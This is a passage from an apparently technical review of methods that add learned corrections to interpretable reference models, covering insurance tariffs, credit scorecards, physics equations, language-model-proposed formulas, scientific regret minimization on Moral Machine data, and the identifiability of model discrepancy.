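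Gawłowski and Wang conclude from the policy's lack of claims that this correction was in the right direction, but one policy without claims is very weak evidence. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, a policy with 0.294 expected claims has none about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for one with 0.111. The patterns across many test policies are more informative. The coefficient for driver age needed to rise for the youngest drivers and change sign between 22 and 38, but it was about right for older ones, which suggests splitting age into three bands. The adjustments for area code stayed within the standard errors of the tariff's coefficients, so the tariff seems to miss little there. The largest adjustments for the car's age were for new cars that run on regular petrol, which fits the interaction that Havrylenko and Heger found.

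But part of that last pattern may come from dividing by the car's age. A contribution of −0.6 changes the coefficient by −0.6 for a one-year-old car but by only −0.06 for a ten-year-old one. An auditor should also plot the undivided contributions, which the software provides.

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) warn in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that when two factors are highly correlated, SHAP sometimes gives one a positive contribution and the other a negative one. Attributions also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the main reason given for an applicant's low score changed when the applicant was compared with successful applicants whose payment histories were closer to their own.

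The corrected tariff was almost as accurate as boosted trees alone. Compared with predicting the same claim frequency for everyone, the tariff reduced the deviance by 4.2 per cent, the tariff with its correction by 12.1 per cent, and boosted trees alone by 12.7 per cent. An insurer can also limit the correction. If it allows only factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the example policy's factor rises from 0.378 to 0.5, before a small rescaling that keeps the average factor at one. Gawłowski and Wang suggest widening the limits gradually as people gain confidence in the model.

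### An interpretability ratio for credit decisions

For lenders, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, propose measuring how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. Their reference is a logistic regression that predicts a probability p(x). They don't use an offset. Boosted trees learn to predict the raw residual, y − p(x), and the final prediction is

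p(x) + α(x)·r(x),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here r(x) is the predicted residual, and the weight α(x) is largest when p(x) is near 0.5, where the scorecard is least certain. The *interpretability ratio* is

ρ(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + |α(x)·r(x)|).

A prediction is "fully interpretable" if ρ is at least 0.9, "partially interpretable" from 0.7 up to 0.9, and "ML-driven" below 0.7. Below 0.7, the scorecard's points are no longer enough to explain the prediction. These thresholds are meant to be indicative.

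They report results for two data sets. The first covers 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, 22 per cent of whom defaulted the following month. Its results come from Kanziga's earlier thesis. The second covers 23,524 people in household surveys in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, 14 per cent of whom had a bank account. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Platt scaling is a recalibration that fits two numbers.

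| Model | Taiwan AUC | Taiwan Brier | East Africa AUC | East Africa Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.719 | 0.207 | 0.854 | 0.158 |
| Scorecard with Platt scaling | not reported | not reported | 0.854 | 0.088 |
| Boosted trees alone | 0.775 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.143 |
| Scorecard plus correction | 0.776 | 0.139 | 0.869 | 0.092 |
| The same with Platt scaling | 0.776 | 0.136 | 0.869 | 0.085 |

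On both the Taiwan and East African data, the correction ranks people better than the scorecard does, and about as well as boosted trees alone. The paper reports Brier score reductions of 23 per cent for Taiwan and 46 per cent for East Africa, but the first is relative to boosted trees and the second to the scorecard. Relative to the scorecard, the Taiwan reduction is 34 per cent. Platt scaling alone achieves most of the improvement on the East African data, so Kanziga and colleagues credit the correction with improving the ranking but not the calibration.

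The scorecard is poorly calibrated because its training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which inflates its probabilities. A learner trained on raw residuals has to undo this inflation as well as find what the scorecard missed. So some of the "opaque" correction is probably a simple rescaling that the lender could have written down, and the ratio would then make the model look more opaque than it is.

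The two data sets divided into regions in much the same way:

| Region | Taiwan: share | Taiwan: defaulted | East Africa: share | East Africa: had an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interpretable | 6.3% | 69.5% | 6.4% | 53.8% |
| Partially interpretable | 28.6% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| ML-driven | 65.1% | 12.5% | 59.4% | 6.5% |

Kanziga and colleagues caution that the scorecard's dominance for the borrowers most likely to default is less reassuring than it looks, because it follows partly from the formula. The ratio uses probabilities, so a high p(x) tends to produce a high ρ. If the correction adds 0.05 to a scorecard prediction of 0.80, ρ is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. If it adds the same amount to a prediction of 0.10, ρ is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the prediction counts as ML-driven.

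The ratio also depends on which label counts as positive. If the lender models repayment instead of default, the second borrower's prediction becomes 0.90 and the correction −0.05. The ratio becomes 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the same decision counts as fully interpretable. Using log-odds would remove this dependence, and Kanziga and colleagues leave that version for future work. But a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so any correction there would reduce the ratio to zero.

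### Who lands in the opaque region

Kanziga and colleagues then compared how often different groups in the East African test data fell into the ML-driven region. The share was 66.4 per cent for rural respondents and 48.2 per cent for urban ones. It was 68.3 per cent for people with primary education or less and 35.9 per cent for those with more. It was 70.2 per cent in Uganda and 48.4 per cent in Kenya. Women and men were almost equal, at 59.4 and 59.5 per cent. If a lender used this model, rural and less educated applicants would more often receive a decision that the scorecard's points could not explain.

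The paper attributes the gaps to the scorecard's greater uncertainty about disadvantaged groups. The formula may also contribute, because a group with few bank accounts gets low predicted probabilities, which reduce ρ for a correction of any given size. Recomputing the ratio with the label reversed would show how much of each gap remains.

The ratio is a poor guide to where the correction helps most. The study treats respondents with little education, no phone or no formal job as "thin-file" applicants. For them, the correction raised AUC from 0.782 to 0.840, about four times the gain for the whole sample, although the estimates for this group are imprecise. Yet the group's average ratio was slightly higher than the whole sample's, at 0.718 against 0.703. Equal ratios also don't imply equal outcomes. The model predicted account ownership for women at 0.43 times the rate for men, well below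 the 0.8 minimum in a common rule of thumb for discrimination. The paper's text wrongly lists gender as the only attribute that passes this rule.

The East African target is account ownership rather than default, which the authors call their most consequential limitation. Whether someone has an account depends partly on whether there is a bank branch nearby, while a lender observes default only among people it has already accepted. The sizes of the gaps therefore may not carry over to loans. The study does show that a lender can run such an audit with ordinary data.

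Kanziga and colleagues also used SHAP to interpret the correction in the ML-driven region. The largest contributions came from having no mobile phone, age, being head of the household, and living in Kenya or Rwanda. These were all already inputs to the scorecard, so the correction was using them differently. It tended to lower predictions for Kenyans in this region and raise them for Rwandans. The authors suggest that the scorecard's points for Kenya reflect the country's many account holders and are too high for Kenyans who are rural or less educated. Each country in these data has only one survey year, so a difference between years could produce the same pattern.

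### Should the lender add the missing terms and drop the correction?

If the scorecard's points for Kenya are too generous to rural Kenyans, a lender could add a term for rural Kenyans and dispense with the trees. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe, takes this idea further. It predicts the log-odds of default as a sum of curves:

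log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected terms for pairs of factors.

The program trains one curve at a time, in rotation and in very small steps. A lender can plot each curve and read from it exactly what a given income or loan amount adds to the prediction.

Schwartz and colleagues compared the EBM with other models on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, training on loans up to July 2015 and testing on later ones. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.674 for the EBM. Ten of the 87 inputs were enough for almost the full performance. Adding nine interactions improved the accuracy measures by at most 0.4 per cent, and one interaction made small loans to high earners look riskier than large loans to low earners. On these data, a lender would have no reason to keep an opaque correction.

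However, the Lending Club data are a weak test of the idea, because boosted trees beat logistic regression by only 0.003. In Taiwan the difference was 0.056, so a correction could have added much more. Schwartz and colleagues did not test a scorecard with a correction, and nobody in these two studies fitted an EBM to the Taiwan data. Insurance results are mixed. Côté and Côté found that the EBM and boosted trees had the same average rank for accuracy across three prediction tasks on Belgian data. On the French data, adding one interaction to Havrylenko and Heger's tariff lowered the test deviance from 0.3749 to 0.3696, while boosted trees with an offset lowered it to 0.3431. One readable term therefore achieved about a sixth of the boosted trees' improvement. Further terms would probably achieve more, but each would make the tariff longer.

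Extra terms can also make a model harder to explain. Krúpová and colleagues warn that when a model includes interactions, an effect can't be divided uniquely between the single-factor curves and the pairs unless the modeller imposes a rule, such as keeping them uncorrelated. The choice of pairs can also be unstable. When Côté and Côté retrained an EBM on more data, most of the interactions that changed greatly appeared in only one of the two versions. A customer could then get a different explanation for a similar premium after a routine update.

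An insurer can avoid some of these problems by using an EBM as the correction, with the old model's predictions as the offset. Côté and Côté did this when retraining, and it halved the change in the model's curves in eight of nine comparisons. Each curve then shows what the new data change about one factor, so the insurer doesn't need SHAP. The actuary can add a convincing curve to the tariff and fit a new correction to the remaining error. Once the correction stops improving predictions for new policies, the insurer can leave it out of the prices but still refit it every year to detect the tariff's next failing.

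## Can the correction say what the reference is missing?

An actuary can find out which factors a correction uses, and for which policies, without learning why the tariff was wrong for those policies. Biparva and colleagues raise this as an objection to any correction that adds something to the reference's output. Even a small addition shows only how much the output has to change. Where the reference predicts poorly, most of the prediction also comes from the added model, which is usually opaque, so the auditor can understand least about the cases that most need explaining.

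The +12 for old houses has this problem, because pipes behind plaster, longer travel times or a shortage of plumbers would explain it equally well. One remedy is to allow only corrections that people can read, such as a changed input, a changed parameter or a new term in an equation. But the correction can then describe only failings that fit the chosen form.

### Changing the input

Biparva and colleagues call the reference f the Pupil and the learner the Tutor. The Tutor is a neural network that takes the inputs x and returns a small change ε, and the prediction becomes f(x + ε). Training minimises

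prediction error of f(x + ε) + λ‖ε‖²,

where ‖ε‖² is the sum of the squared changes and λ sets how heavily they count. If λ were zero, any change that gave the right answer would do. A positive λ favours small changes, so a large one suggests that the reference needed it.

They tested this on the ideal gas law, P = nRT/V. They simulated round particles bouncing in a two-dimensional box, in 120 cases covering 15 volumes and 8 temperatures. Because the particles took up space, the law predicted too little pressure in small boxes, and the gap grew with temperature. The Tutor could change both V and T. After training, the predictions matched the simulated pressures almost perfectly, and in small boxes the Tutor mainly reduced V.

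A physicist can make sense of that. The centre of a particle cannot come closer to a wall than the particle's radius, so the particles have less room than the full box. Van der Waals's equation, a nineteenth-century refinement of the gas law, contains a similar correction:

P = nRT/(V − b) − a/V².

The constant b accounts for the space the particles take up, and a accounts for the attraction between them. The simulated particles did not attract one another, so only b has a counterpart in the Tutor's changes.

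Biparva and colleagues suggest that a program for discovering equations could recover an expression like van der Waals's from these changes. They did not try it, and the penalty would probably get in the way. Suppose the true law is P = nRT/(V − b) and the Tutor may change only the volume. Ideally it would subtract b everywhere. For small changes, however, the loss is lowest when it subtracts

b × k²/(k² + λ), with k = nRT/V².

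Here k measures how steeply the predicted pressure falls as the volume grows. The Tutor subtracts nearly all of b in a small, hot box, where k is large, and almost nothing in a large box, where k is close to zero. The actual changes were larger at small volumes, as expected, so an equation fitted to them would mix the physics with the effect of the penalty.

The data also give no reason to change the volume rather than the temperature, since raising the temperature by 10 per cent has exactly the same effect on the predicted pressure as dividing the volume by 1.1. The penalty breaks the tie, and the result depends on how the program scales the two inputs.

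Biparva and colleagues also tried the scheme on a reference that is hard to interpret, a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixel values. It classified 91 per cent of the test images correctly. Changing pixels directly would have taken a lot of computation and risked overfitting, so they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, in this case 32, and redraws it from them. The Tutor changes those numbers, and the logistic regression classifies the redrawn image. Accuracy rose to 98.5 per cent. Redrawing the images without the Tutor gave 91.7 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the Tutor's changes.

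The Tutor's changes are easy to see. It closed the loop of a badly drawn 0 in one image and lengthened a stroke of a 4 in another. Biparva and colleagues infer that the logistic regression fails on digits with unusual shapes, which is plausible for a method that weighs each pixel separately. But the Tutor was trained on the correct labels. To redraw a 0 that the reference misclassified as a 9, it has to recognize the image as a 0, so much of the recognition may happen in the Tutor. The redrawn image shows what a 0 must look like for the reference to classify it correctly, but it is weaker evidence of why the reference misclassified the original.

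### Changing the reference's parameters

Gawłowski and Wang's adjusted coefficients described a correction in the insurance tariff's own terms. Sobieczky, Mahmoud and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI by BAPC*, get a similar description by fitting the reference twice. BAPC stands for "before and after correction parameter comparison". They first fit the reference to the data, which gives parameters θ, and train an opaque model to predict the residuals. They then subtract the predicted residuals from the outcomes of cases near the one they want to explain, and refit the reference to get θ′. The explanation is the difference θ − θ′.

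The subtraction has to be local. If the reference is a least-squares line and the analyst subtracts the predicted residuals everywhere, the difference is

θ − θ′ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε̂,

where X is the table of inputs and ε̂ the list of predicted residuals. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every input, so Xᵀ multiplied by the true residuals is exactly zero. The better the opaque model predicts them, the closer the explanation comes to "no change".

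One of their examples is a sphere falling through air. They simulated its speed at 100 moments over three seconds, 90 of them in the first two. The reference was a straight line, which implies constant acceleration. The true acceleration falls from 9.8 metres per second squared at the start to about 1.5 after three seconds. BAPC correctly identified the line's slope as too low for the first two seconds and too high for the third, even when they added noise to the speeds. An engineer could infer that something increasingly holds the sphere back as it speeds up, though the output contains nothing about air. Sobieczky and colleagues chose where to divide the three seconds themselves. They found that the choice of neighbourhood had more effect than the noise on how well the parameters represented the correction, and they left the best choice to future work.

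In their other example, the cause lies outside the reference's parameters. A simulated seller ordered stock before knowing the demand. Half of the orders were the best possible, and the other half were one unit too large. The reference's only free parameter controlled demand, so BAPC expressed the correction as a change in "effective" demand, although the planted cause was over-ordering. An auditor who took the parameter literally would investigate the customers instead of the seller. Both examples used artificial data, and Sobieczky and colleagues tested explanations only in cases where they already knew the cause.

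### Finding the missing terms of an equation

Mojgani, Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Interpretable structural model error discovery from sparse assimilation increments*, look for terms that the reference lacks altogether. Their method is called MEDIDA, and the reference is a set of equations for how a fluid changes over time. The program starts the equations from an observed state, runs them for one short step and compares the result with the next observation. The gap, divided by the length of the step, estimates the error in the rate of change:

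h ≈ (observed state − predicted state)/Δt.

The program then regresses h on a library of candidate terms and drops those whose coefficients are too uncertain. The remaining terms form an equation that a physicist can read and add to the reference.

Mojgani and colleagues tested MEDIDA on a simplified model of the atmosphere with turbulent flow in two layers. They made twelve faulty copies of the model by altering or deleting parts such as surface drag, cooling and the heights of mountains. They gave MEDIDA a library of 85 terms and 100 pairs of snapshots from the correct model, with the two snapshots in each pair about seven simulated minutes apart.

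With complete snapshots, MEDIDA repaired eleven of the twelve copies. In one of them, a quadratic drag term had replaced the correct linear one, −0.07∇²ψ₂, where ψ₂ describes the flow in the lower layer. MEDIDA's correction removed the quadratic term and added −0.0704∇²ψ₂, which is within 0.6 per cent of the right coefficient. A neural network trained on the same gaps might also have repaired the forecasts, but nobody could have told from the network that the drag had the wrong form.

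The copy it could not repair lacked hyperdiffusion, a term that removes very small-scale motion and keeps long simulations stable. This term has so little effect over a single step that numerical errors can hide it. Mojgani and colleagues warn that any method based on short-term gaps will miss such failings, and they say cloud microphysics may behave the same way.

Real observations also have gaps, which Mojgani and colleagues tried filling with neural networks. On complete snapshots, the networks' relative error was only about 0.25 per cent, but they reproduced the large swirls well and the small ones badly. The library contains derivatives up to the eighth order, which magnify small-scale errors, and MEDIDA failed on every copy when it used the networks' versions of the snapshots. Adding a layer of random sine and cosine functions to the networks solved most of the problem. With 5 per cent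 of the grid points missing, MEDIDA then failed on only two copies, one of them the copy without hyperdiffusion.

Even with the improved networks and complete snapshots, MEDIDA sometimes added false terms. In two copies with missing cooling terms, it restored the cooling but also added two false terms with coefficients of about 0.01. Mojgani and colleagues consider these small and expect someone who knows the physics to recognise them as spurious. The missing cooling terms also had coefficients of 0.01, so the size of a coefficient alone does not separate real terms from false ones.

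The researchers had planted all twelve faults, and the library contained the terms needed to repair them. With a real atmosphere, nobody knows whether the library is complete, and the model's faults are not the only cause of the gaps.

### Letting a language model propose the formula

A library requires someone to list the possible terms in advance. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, have a language model propose them instead. Their method, MARICL, works on tables of data and selects the training cases with the largest residuals, by default the top 30 per cent. It gives these to the language model with a description of each column. The language model writes a hypothesis about what the reference misses and turns it into a short explanation and a formula. The program runs the formula, returns the cases that are still wrong and prompts the language model for a revision,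 up to ten times. It keeps the version that does best on separate validation data. The final prediction adds a weighted average of two such formulas to the reference. This average is usually scaled down for cases unlike those the formulas came from.

One data set records how much protein a test-tube reaction yields with different amounts of reagents. For one reaction, a linear reference predicted a yield of 0.58, and the true yield was 0.72. The language model proposed that the reference misses a joint effect of two reagents, NAD and spermidine, and its first formula was 0.5 × NAD × spermidine. After a round of criticism, it added the term 0.5F/(0.5 + F), where F is the concentration of folinic acid. This term levels off at high concentrations. With NAD at 0.8, spermidine at 0.7 and folinic acid at 0.3, the revised formula gives 0.28 + 0.19 = 0.47. The formula's weight for this reaction was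 0.28, and the other formula contributed almost nothing, so the prediction rose by 0.28 × 0.47 = 0.13, to 0.71.

Over the whole data set, the share of variance explained (R²) rose from 0.41 to 0.65 with the linear reference and from 0.58 to 0.73 with the boosted-tree reference. MARICL improved its reference on all nine benchmarks. It also beat the best competing method on five of the eight real ones, but none of these leads was statistically significant after allowing for the number of tests. On the other three, it lost to TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables.

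A formula can raise R² without containing the effects the reference was missing. Rezaei and Krishnan therefore built artificial data with two planted effects, an interaction between x₂ and x₅ and an effect of x₄ that levels off, and told the language model that the meaning of the columns was unknown. All eight formulas it kept, across a regression and a classification task, contained both effects, and none used the one irrelevant column. In the regression task, R² rose from 0.37 to 0.91. The result is encouraging, but it comes from two runs of each task.

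The sentences are less trustworthy than the formulas. When Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of the reagents in the protein data, the language model wrote an equally fluent biochemical explanation about the wrong substances, and the corrected model still reached an R² of 0.49. Readers can catch some of these errors, since two raters without expert training flagged 80 of 100 corrections from the shuffled data. Replacing the column names with meaningless codes preserved about two thirds of the gain on two data sets, so much of the structure came from the data rather than from remembered biochemistry.

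Rezaei and Krishnan also tested MARICL's formulas on other experimental batches by applying those learned on one plate of reactions, unchanged, to eight other plates. On the four plates that used the same reagent protocol, the formulas improved the reference in 95.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 62.1 per cent for formulas from a conventional search program and 57.7 per cent for an explainable boosting machine. On the four plates with a different protocol, MARICL's formulas helped in only 2.7 per cent of comparisons, and both alternatives did better. The formulas therefore capture a pattern specific to the reagent protocol.

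The 95.3 per cent also depends on averaging two formulas and blending the result equally with the reference's prediction. An auditor reads single formulas, and without the blending these improved predictions on a new plate in only 51.7 per cent of comparisons. That is still better than the alternatives did under the same conditions.

### Which errors deserve an explanation?

MARICL starts from the largest residuals. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a large data set these are mostly noise, because the largest random error tends to grow with the number of cases. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is typically about 2.7 among 100 cases and about 5 among a million. A real failing of size 3 would probably be near the top of the list in the smaller data set, but in the larger one about 2,700 cases would exceed 3 by chance.

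Their method, *scientific regret minimization*, compares the reference g with a flexible model f̂ rather than with the data y. The flexible model is trained on the data to estimate the truth f. The raw residual is y − g, and the *smoothed residual* is f̂ − g. The noise in one case has little influence on a model trained on millions of others, so the smoothed residual mainly reflects the reference's predictable errors, which are the ones a scientist has reason to regret.

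Smoothing replaces the noise with the flexible model's own errors, so it helps only if those are small enough. The mean square of the smoothed residual, with E for an average over cases, is

E(f̂ − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E(f̂ − f)².

For the raw residual, the variance of the noise, σ², takes the place of the last two terms. Agrawal and colleagues therefore prefer the smoothed residual when

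2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E(f̂ − f)² < σ².

More data reduce the flexible model's errors but leave σ² unchanged, so a large enough data set should satisfy the condition.

The condition can also hold when the smoothed residuals are uninformative. Suppose the flexible model has learned exactly the same mistakes as the reference, so that f̂ = g. The left side is then −E(f − g)², which is below any σ², yet every smoothed residual is zero and the auditor finds nothing. The raw residual differs from the reference's true error by the noise, and the smoothed residual differs from it by f̂ − f, so a safer requirement is E(f̂ − f)² < σ². In Agrawal and colleagues' simulations with a known polynomial, smoothed residuals tracked the true errors better once the network's error fell below the noise. With real data f is unknown, so they used a rougher sign, the point at which the network began to predict better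 than the reference.

### Four people, a dog and three cats

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to about 15 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should spare. Their reference gives each kind of person or animal a value and adds up the values in each group. It subtracts a penalty if the group is crossing illegally, and another if the car would have to swerve to save it. The difference between the two totals determines the predicted share of people who save each group. The flexible model was a neural network with the same information.

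The largest raw residual came from a dilemma that 649 participants had judged. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. More than 99 per cent of participants chose to kill the people, whereas the reference had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. An analyst who trusted the raw residual would have looked for a reason to prefer the animals. Agrawal and colleagues looked at 44 similar dilemmas and found that between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants killed the humans, so the reference was probably right and the data for this dilemma wrong.

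They call the odd result noise, but ordinary sampling noise cannot produce it. If the true rate were 17 per cent, a sample of 649 people would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a fault in the data is far more likely. The fault barely affected the network because only one dilemma had it. If a bias ran through a whole class of human choices, the network would learn it and smoothing would preserve it.

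The largest smoothed residuals pointed to a real failing of the reference in dilemmas where the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one of them, 30 per cent of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27 per cent and the reference 70. Agrawal and colleagues traced the reference's error to its coefficients, in which the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. They added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of the signal or the car's lane. Another group of large smoothed residuals suggested a rule that favours the young over the old.

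Both rules matched contrasts that the experiment's designers had deliberately built in. There were six such contrasts, including men against women and larger groups against smaller ones, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six and repeated the process. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with the signal and the car's lane. AUC, as before, measures how well a model ranks cases:

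| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final model is as accurate as the network, and every weight in it has a name. But the gain in accuracy is only 1.2 percentage points, and the analysts chose the new rules by studying the same collection of choices. They needed new data to find out whether the patterns were real.

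### Testing the patterns on new people

Agrawal and colleagues took three of the later patterns, registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

Once the reference had a rule favouring humans over animals, it began to make errors when the human was a criminal. In the experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved criminals between 11 and 28 per cent less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

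Another concerned children who cross illegally. Suppose participants choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with one more woman on each side. A reference that adds up values predicts the same answer both times. In the Moral Machine data, the extra adult made participants less willing to save the children's side, but only when that side was crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight others. They found significant differences in three of the four and in one of the eight. This partly confirms their predictions, and the one unexpected difference could be a false alarm, since eight tests at the 5 per cent level will produce at least one about a third of the time.

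The remaining pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for the person participants valued more, such as a woman rather than a man, they treated the missing signal as about halfway between legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading for the person they valued less, they treated that person almost as if he were crossing illegally. All four predicted differences were significant, and the four comparisons where no difference was predicted showed no significant difference.

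The experiments confirm how people choose, but not why. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants excuse children who do not understand that they are breaking the law, and that participants interpret a missing signal in favor of the person they want to save. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

Even so, none of the other methods has produced a finding with this kind of support. The explanations for the gas, the falling sphere and the turbulent flow matched answers the researchers already knew, and the digit classifier's higher accuracy shows a better fit to test images. MARICL's formulas predicted yields on new plates, but Rezaei and Krishnan did not run a reaction to check whether NAD and spermidine act together.

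### Automating the search

Scientific regret minimization normally requires enough data to train a new network for each task, and a person to look for patterns in the residuals. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) replaces the new network and the person with existing models. Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, supplies the predictions. Qwen3-32B, a language model, receives the reference's code and the choices the reference predicts badly, then rewrites the code.

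They tested this on a task in which people judge which of two products is better from the ratings of four experts. The experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time when their two ratings differ. The starting references were simple strategies from the psychology of decision-making, such as following the best expert who has a preference, or counting approvals. The program flags a choice if its log-probability is at least 0.05 higher under Centaur than under the reference. For example, if a choice has a probability of 0.60 under the reference, its probability under Centaur must be at least 0.63 for the program to flag it.

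After five rounds, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.7 and the best had 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). Many of the models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, by an amount that varied from person to person. This strategy falls between following the best expert and weighing all four. The program found a sensible account but not a new phenomenon, since psychologists had already proposed a strategy of this kind.

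The participants were not in Centaur's training data, so its predictions are a fair guide. But Binz and colleagues scored the rewritten models on the same people's choices that had guided the revisions. They ran ten searches from each of three starting points, and AIC penalizes each free parameter in the final formula but not the many formulas the program tried along the way. They did not run a new experiment afterward, so the evidence so far is an improved fit.

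Automation also removes a safeguard. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a person to choose the new features, partly to exclude patterns that predict well but mean nothing, such as the hospital-specific traces that some networks have learned from medical images. In the automated version, Qwen3-32B is prompted to return code without explanation, so someone still has to work out afterwards what each revision means and whether it describes how people decide.

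## Does the correction measure only the reference's errors?

Even a correction that people can read is hard to interpret if the reference could have fit part of what the correction fits. Suppose outcomes follow y = 2x exactly. A reference of 2x with no correction fits them perfectly, and so does a reference of 1.5x with a correction of 0.5x. An auditor who saw only the second model might conclude that the reference misses a quarter of every outcome, yet a reference of the same form can predict every outcome exactly. More data on x and y cannot decide between the two models, because their predictions are identical. The size of a correction alone therefore doesn't show how well a reference of that form can fit the outcomes.

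These models are not *identifiable*, meaning that the data do not determine a single way to divide the prediction between reference and correction. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2021) shows that this problem arises whenever a linear formula and a neural network share inputs. The network can also learn a linear effect, so the prediction is wx + mx + f(x), where w is the readable coefficient, mx is the linear effect inside the network, and f(x) is everything else. Moving part of m into w leaves every prediction unchanged, so a fitted w of 1.5 may depend on little more than the parameter values at the start of training.

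### What freezing the reference settles

If the analyst freezes the reference at 1.5x before training the learner, only a correction of 0.5x fits. This is the advantage of boosting on a frozen scorecard. With the reference fixed, enough good data will reveal its error wherever there are cases. If training adjusts the reference and the correction together, the split between them depends on starting values, learning rates and penalties.

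Freezing doesn't explain the error, though. The reference might have the wrong slope, or it might lack a second mechanism whose effect happens to be proportional to x. Freezing also doesn't correct faults in the recorded outcomes. And if someone chose the frozen value by fitting the reference to earlier data, the reference may already have absorbed part of the effect it was missing, and the correction will then have the wrong shape.

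### The simple machine

Kennedy and O'Hagan's model of discrepancy, in its simplest form, is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where z is an observation, η is the simulation with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is noise. They estimated θ and δ together, so their method faces the identifiability problem in full. In 2014 Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied it with an example they called the simple machine, which O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, also sets out. A machine turns effort x into work. The reference predicts βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and similar effects, so it delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4 it delivers 2.17 units of work instead of 2.60.

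An analyst who leaves out the discrepancy fits a straight line through the origin. The table gives the estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
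| unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true value. More data only make the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate, whose value depends on the range of the data.

Suppose the analyst freezes the reference at 0.565 and trains a correction on the same range. The correction will be positive up to an effort of about 3 and negative above it. An auditor who took the correction literally would look for something that helps the machine at low effort, even though no such thing exists.

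Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate parameter estimates either. O'Hagan's other example is an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. When he fitted an imperfect formula to the early part of the curve, the estimated heating rate was 10.6, close to the true 10, but the predicted peak temperature was 19.4 instead of 12.2. When he fitted it to a later and longer stretch, the predicted peak was 11.9, which is nearly right, but the estimated heating rate was 12.8.

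Kennedy and O'Hagan's usual discrepancy term is a zero-mean Gaussian process, which treats δ as an unknown smooth curve that is as likely to lie above zero as below it. Adding this vague term to the simple machine made the estimate of β much less certain. More data no longer narrowed the estimate around a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more observations, but more observations didn't help at an effort of 6, outside that range.

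O'Hagan explains that for any β, a discrepancy equal to the real curve minus βx makes the sum match reality. Even unlimited data would reveal only the real curve within their range, not β, so the choice of β depends on the prior assumptions. Here the vague prior on the discrepancy is centred on zero, which favours the wrong β. The discrepancy has to reach −0.43 at an effort of 4 if β has its true value, but it stays within 0.1 of zero over the whole range if β is 0.565.

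The informed version adds what an engineer might know about friction. The discrepancy and its slope are both zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The condition on the slope at zero is especially useful because it makes β equal to the real curve's initial slope, which is 0.65. A β of 0.565 would need a discrepancy with an initial slope of 0.085, which the condition rules out. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. An auditor reads a correction to learn what the discrepancy looks like, but here the analyst had to know much of that beforehand. To predict beyond the data, the analyst must also know how the discrepancy behaves there.

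### Projecting the network away from the readable part

Rügamer and colleagues don't rely on knowledge of the missing effect. They forbid the network to contribute anything that the readable part could express. Let X be the table of inputs to the linear formula, with one row per case, and U the table of signals in the network's second-to-last layer. The prediction is

Xβ + (I − P)Uγ, with P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ,

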